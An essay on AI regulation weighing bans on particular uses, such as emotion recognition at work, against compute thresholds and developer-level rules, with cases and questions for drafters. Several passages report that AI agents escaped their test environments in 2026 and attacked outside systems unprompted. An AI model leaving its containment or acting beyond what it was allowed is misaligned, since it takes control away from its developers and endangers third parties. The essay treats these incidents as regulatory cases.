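The research exemption would give an employer little help, because trying out an emotion detector on real staff is a real-world trial, and the Act's prohibitions still apply to such trials. The exemption could matter a great deal to developers. If the courts accept the lawyers' argument, a company could test a powerful model internally for months, with agents capable of attacking outside systems, before the EU's duties applied to it.

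## Choosing between a ban on a use and a capability threshold

Lawmakers need both use bans and capability thresholds if they want to prevent the harms that each one misses, though much of the published debate treats them as competing options. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped their test environments in 2026, no customer had asked them to attack anyone. A ban on a use could not have prevented this, because nobody had chosen to use them that way. A capability threshold cannot stop a call centre from scoring its staff's anger with a small program, because the program would fall below the threshold.

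### The case for regulating uses

*AI as Normal Technology*, a paper by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defends regulating uses. They argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on context, which a model often lacks. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker emails an employee to steal a password. The attacker searches social media for personal details, has a model write a persuasive message, and uses the password to break in. Only the attacker's own code shows how these steps fit together, so the model cannot distinguish the attacker's request from a marketing department's request for a persuasive email.

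Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restrictions on models will either block useful work or fail to stop determined attackers. They would put the main defences where attacks arrive, such as in email filters, browsers and staff training. They approve of regulators emphasising use over development, but make an exception for transparency requirements.

That exception brings them closer to the existing thresholds than their general position suggests. California and New York mainly require large developers to disclose information, which Narayanan and Kapoor could support. Their argument is much stronger against a law that bans models above a capability threshold.

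They also criticise regulating uses by labelling a whole domain, such as insurance or hiring, "high-risk". An insurer may use AI to reject claims or merely to read scanned forms, and risk varies more between such tasks than between domains. The EU's emotion-recognition ban mostly avoids this criticism because it names a practice as well as a setting, so a school can still use AI to read scanned forms.

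A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Someone who considers fears of superintelligence speculative can therefore still support a ban on scoring employees' moods.

### The veto of SB 1047

California Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness caused such harm. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial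 California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system "is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data.

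The first objection is correct about what thresholds miss, but it is a reason to add a rule for small models rather than to leave large ones unregulated. The second does not fit the harms the bill was meant to prevent, because someone who uses a model to help make a pathogen may work in a spare room, which no legislator would list as a high-risk environment. Newsom also made the burden sound wider than it was. The duties fell on the developer, so a customer who asked the model for a cooking recipe would have had no duties, though the developer might have passed on its costs.

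Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied in a press release that the veto left developers of extremely powerful AI with no binding restrictions from US policymakers. He said voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It has the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations, and also applies regardless of the setting in which people use a model. The main difference is that SB 53 requires disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of care. The veto is therefore better evidence of how much California was willing to require of developers in 2024 than of a lasting preference for regulating uses.

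### Harms that come before any declared use

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early case for regulating the most capable models. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They accepted that rules for settings such as policing can be valuable, but expected them to miss some of the most severe risks, for three reasons.

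Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so legislators may not know which uses to list. Safeguards also often fail once a model is in use, because people keep finding ways around them. Models also spread beyond the people they were meant for. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it, and within a week people had posted copies on several websites. After that, a government could still forbid particular uses, but nobody could recall the copies.

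The paper adds that criminals and hostile governments are harder to regulate than companies in safety-critical industries. An employer has an address, a reputation and assets that an authority can seize, so a ban on a use can deter it. A fine for using AI in a prohibited way will not deter a criminal who is already willing to commit murder. To make such a person's task harder, a law has to regulate someone else, usually the developer.

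*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a later review of British policy, supports choosing the developer, arguing that developers can assess a system's capabilities better than their customers can. Developers can also change the system's training data or teach it to refuse harmful requests, which a school that buys an AI tutor cannot do.

These arguments support duties before release, but they do not show that computing power is the right measure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments use computing power as a substitute for capability because they often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or even released.

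Supporters of thresholds do not usually want them to replace rules on uses. Heim and Koessler (2024) wrote in *Training Compute Thresholds* that most requirements in a full set of AI rules should not depend on compute. Anderljung and colleagues left dangerous specialised models to other laws. They cited a drug-discovery system that generated more than 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers used it to search for poisons. They thought the developer of such a model would be easier to hold liable, because the harm is intended or at least foreseen.

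Koonin (2026), a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks it is broadly feasible for a country to regulate how people use AI at home, but that worldwide limits on frontier development would be hard to verify. This problem matters most for international caps. A government can still require developers to test their models before selling them there, but it cannot stop a foreign rival from training a more dangerous one.

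### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a third option, which is to regulate large developers as companies. Their illustrative text would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year researching and developing general AI models. A covered company would have duties concerning its overall conduct, including how it trains, tests, guards and uses its models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI development resembles banking. Regulators can approve each drug because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. With banks, they supervise the company itself, because its products change constantly and poor management can make a safe one dangerous overnight.

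Some risks do not come from any single model. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. It might also trade on financial markets with a model it keeps to itself. A rule that applies to the company could cover all three.

It would also simplify reporting. Under a model-based law, a developer has to decide whether an updated system counts as a new model. If the developer instead had to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found, it would not have to make that decision.

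Ball and Ramakrishnan reject a law that applies only once a model shows a dangerous property, because it would give developers a reason not to look for such properties.

Their criticism of regulating uses relies on HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that had a material effect on access to jobs, loans and other services. An employer who posted a job advert on social media might have needed an assessment, because algorithms choose who sees the advert. So might an employer who asked a language model to help draft it.

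This is a good argument against broad duties on everyone who uses AI in a sensitive field, but not against a narrow ban. The EU's ban requires no paperwork from a company that does not analyse its employees' emotions. Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude specialised systems such as facial recognition from their proposal, so they do not offer it as a substitute for that ban.

A company could try to escape the spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. Their response is weaker if dangerous models become cheap enough for small companies to build. They concede they have no "very good answer" to the risks from models behind the frontier.

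SB 53 is already partly a rule of this kind, because its heaviest duties also depend on the developer's revenue. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further and suggests that Congress learn from FINRA, the industry body that regulates securities brokers in the US. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a similar body for AI. Its rules would legally bind all frontier developers, who could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts. Critics fear that the industry would control it.

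### Five cases

The choice between these rules is easier to judge on particular harms.

| Case | Ban on the use | Capability threshold | When the better rule applies | Lawful activity it may also stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employer scores its staff's moods | Applies | No practical effect | When a vendor markets the tool for this, or the employer first uses it | Early detection of burnout |
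| A public body secretly profiles residents' politics | Applies if the ban covers the data | No practical effect | When the profiling starts, though discovery may take years | Some investigations of extremists |
| A model finds software flaws at scale | Punishes an attack afterwards | Applies | Before release | Defensive security work, if the rule restricts access |
| An agent acts outside its test environment | Does not fit | Applies if it covers development | During development | Some safety tests |
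| A small model harms pupils in a school | Applies if the ban names the practice | Does not apply | When a vendor markets it to schools, or a school first uses it | Helpful uses of the same tool |

The EU's ban on scoring employees' moods applies as soon as a vendor markets such a tool to employers, even if nobody has lost a job because of it. If an employer built the tool on a model above the compute threshold, the model's developer could meet every safety duty without ending the scoring. The ban also stops employers who want to find overworked staff before they fall ill, which is a drawback.

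For the second case, suppose a city council uses a language model to infer each resident's likely political party from their public posts, then secretly consults the results when it allocates housing. The EU bans inferring political opinions from biometric data, as Sharma notes, but posts are not biometric data. The ban on social scoring might apply, because the council would be penalising people in an unrelated context, and the GDPR gives political opinions special protection. Horiuchi's source-neutral scheme fits better. It would presumptively prohibit the practice because it is hidden, concerns political commitment, and informs a major decision.

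A capability threshold would not help the residents, because sorting posts by party does not require one of the most advanced models. A ban limited to identifiable people would still allow ordinary opinion research. It could obstruct police who are looking for violent extremists, which is why France fought for an exception to the biometric ban. Secrecy is a harder problem, because the ban applies from the first label but residents cannot complain about a list they do not know exists.

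### Software flaws and escaped agents

A hospital and a criminal can use the same AI model to find flaws in the hospital's software, one to fix them and the other to break in. Most countries already prohibit breaking into computers, so another ban on the harmful use would add little, while a ban on searching for flaws would mainly hinder the hospital's defence. A capability threshold lets the government require tests and safeguards before release, when they can still affect who gets the model.

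Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restricting such models is worthwhile. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that automated tools have for years been far better than people at finding flaws. Anyone can download these tools, and defenders have benefited because they have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that limiting access to advanced models may help for a while. But models that anyone can download are only months behind the best, so the two would put the effort into strengthening defences instead.

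The value of those months depends on how quickly people fix the flaws. A large software company might fix many of its own in that time, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that schools, hospitals and small businesses lack the capacity to defend themselves. A delay would help them only if somebody also paid for the repairs, so restricting a model and investing in defence may work better together than either alone.

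A rule about who gets access might work better than one that only allows or blocks release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that existing thresholds specify what developers must do as capability rises, but give little guidance on who may have access. It proposes using the same tests to sort users into tiers. A hospital's security team could then get the model before the general public does. The scheme would need a way to check who is applying, and it would stop working once a developer published the model for download.

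The agent that left its test environment is the clearest case against relying on use bans alone. The developer did not intend the attack, and there was no customer. Laws against hacking could apply afterwards, but they often require intent, which is hard to attribute to anyone here. A capability threshold can require safeguards during development, if the law covers that stage. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act does.

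A rule for developers would fit even better, because containment depends on how a company runs its tests as well as on the model. But the rule should not heavily punish every disclosed failure. A company that risked a large fine whenever a test went wrong might run fewer difficult tests, and so learn less about what its agents can do.

### The small model in the school

Suppose a school buys a program that scores pupils' attention from their webcams, and teachers use the scores in reports. The program marks down a girl with a squint because she never seems to look at the screen. Training the program took 10^17 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Lowering the threshold enough to cover it would also cover a vast number of harmless programs. A spending test would miss it too, because the vendor has far less than $1 billion.

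This is the kind of model that Newsom's veto message warned about, and a setting-based ban can cover it without any estimate of its capability. But the ban might not apply if the program reported only where the girl was looking, even though her report would be just as bad. The ban could also stop a teacher from using attention scores to notice that a pupil needed glasses.

### What other legislatures chose

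Texas abandoned HB 1709 for a law based largely on intent. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. An unequal effect alone does not prove that intent. The law also prohibits systems that intentionally encourage suicide, violence or crime, and restricts social scoring and some biometric identification by government bodies. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and must give a company 60 days to correct a breach before suing.

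An intent test spares companies that cause harm by accident, and it does not require legislators to foresee every harmful setting. But it would do little about mood scoring. A Texas employer who scored everyone's anger to improve customer service would have no unlawful intent, even if the software made more mistakes about Black employees. The Texas law also forbids AI made with the "sole intent" of impairing constitutional rights, but the city council could answer that it also wanted to allocate housing efficiently.

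South Korea relies more on duties than on bans. Unlike the EU's AI Act, its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has no list of prohibited practices. It requires companies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI in listed areas, including hiring and the assessment of schoolchildren. It also sets a separate compute threshold, requiring safety measures for models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines, so the law's effect on companies remains largely untested.

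Sharma found no meaningful federal limits on emotion recognition in the US as of 2024. Senator Ron Wyden had called the technology "bunk science" and supported the EU's proposed ban, but the federal standards agency NIST described some of it as emerging experimental work. The few state and local rules Sharma found mainly required notice or checks for bias. Illinois, for example, requires employers to inform applicants and get their consent before AI analyses their video interviews, which is weak protection for applicants who need the job.

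Other governments have protected a kind of data. Horiuchi describes a Colorado law on measurements of the nervous system and a clause in Chile's constitution that protects brain activity and information drawn from it. Like California's rule on neural data, these would probably not cover a mood score from a camera. In its 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology, which is broader but not binding, UNESCO asks governments to consider treating any data that allow inferences about mental states as sensitive.

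US states have moved faster than Congress to regulate the most capable models. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that three states have laws on developers' safety frameworks and that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models using unspecified criteria.

These interventions have some of the drawbacks that Kapoor and Narayanan associate with "extraordinary" government action. They are precautionary, and they restrict companies rather than the people who would misuse the models. But a published threshold at least lets a developer know in advance when the government may intervene, and lets a court check whether the government followed its own rule.

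The state laws also do not guarantee that a model is safe. According to ARI, no US law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, so a developer can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

### How the EU combines the two

EU rules for a single product can apply to different organisations at different times. Suppose a small company builds a tutor on a very capable model. The model's developer has to assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as help with cyberattacks. The small company may not market a version that infers pupils' emotions from their voices, and a school may not use the tutor to do so. If the tutor also marks exams, the high-risk requirements will apply from December 2027.

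A ban on a use and a capability threshold can also reinforce each other. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights that can spread at scale. The AI Office could therefore ask a developer what it has done to stop thousands of employers from using its model to read their staff's emotions. The Office would not need to prove that any particular employer had broken the ban.

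The two rules still leave some harms uncovered. The ban, as the Commission reads it, does not cover an employer who uses a small model to score the words in employees' emails, and the model is below the threshold. A criminal who runs a downloaded model at home is not a deployer if the activity counts as personal. The model's developer may have no heavier duties if training the model took little compute, unless the Commission has designated the model.

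An agent still in development may also escape both rules if the courts accept a broad research exemption. Closing the first gap requires a ban that does not depend on the type of data, closing the second requires tests of smaller models, and closing this third one requires duties that clearly begin before release.

### Questions for a drafter

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that legislators start from their aim when they choose a threshold. To discourage misuse of a particular ability, they might test models for that ability. To deal with society's dependence on one model, they might count its commercial users. The same principle can guide the choice between a threshold and a ban:

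1. **Can you describe the harmful practice without mentioning how powerful the model is?** If so, start with a ban on the practice. If not, go to question 4.
2. **Is the practice harmful everywhere, or only in certain relationships?** Name the relationship if it matters, as with employer and worker. Otherwise ban the practice or its output in every setting.
3. **Can an authority find and deter the people who would break the ban?** If they are employers or public bodies, it can work, though secret uses need a duty to keep records or inform people. If they are criminals, consider what their suppliers could do.
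4. **Could serious harm occur before anyone chooses a use, or become impossible to reverse after release?** If so, put duties on the developer before release, and state whether they cover internal testing.
5. **Do only a few advanced models have the dangerous ability?** If so, use compute to decide which models to test and the results to decide what the developer must do. If small models have it too, regulate the specialised product, or protect whatever people might attack with it.
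6. **Does the danger come from how a company works rather than from one model?** If so, regulate the company, with a size test that it cannot avoid by splitting itself up.
7. **What useful activity would the rule stop?** Write any exception for that activity into the law, with conditions that an authority can check.

A harm may need more than one rule. For the council's secret profiling, the first three questions lead to a ban on inferring residents' politics from any data and a duty to keep records. For the model that finds software flaws, the third question leads to the supplier, and the fourth and fifth lead to tests before release. The drafter must then answer the seventh by deciding how hospitals will get access.
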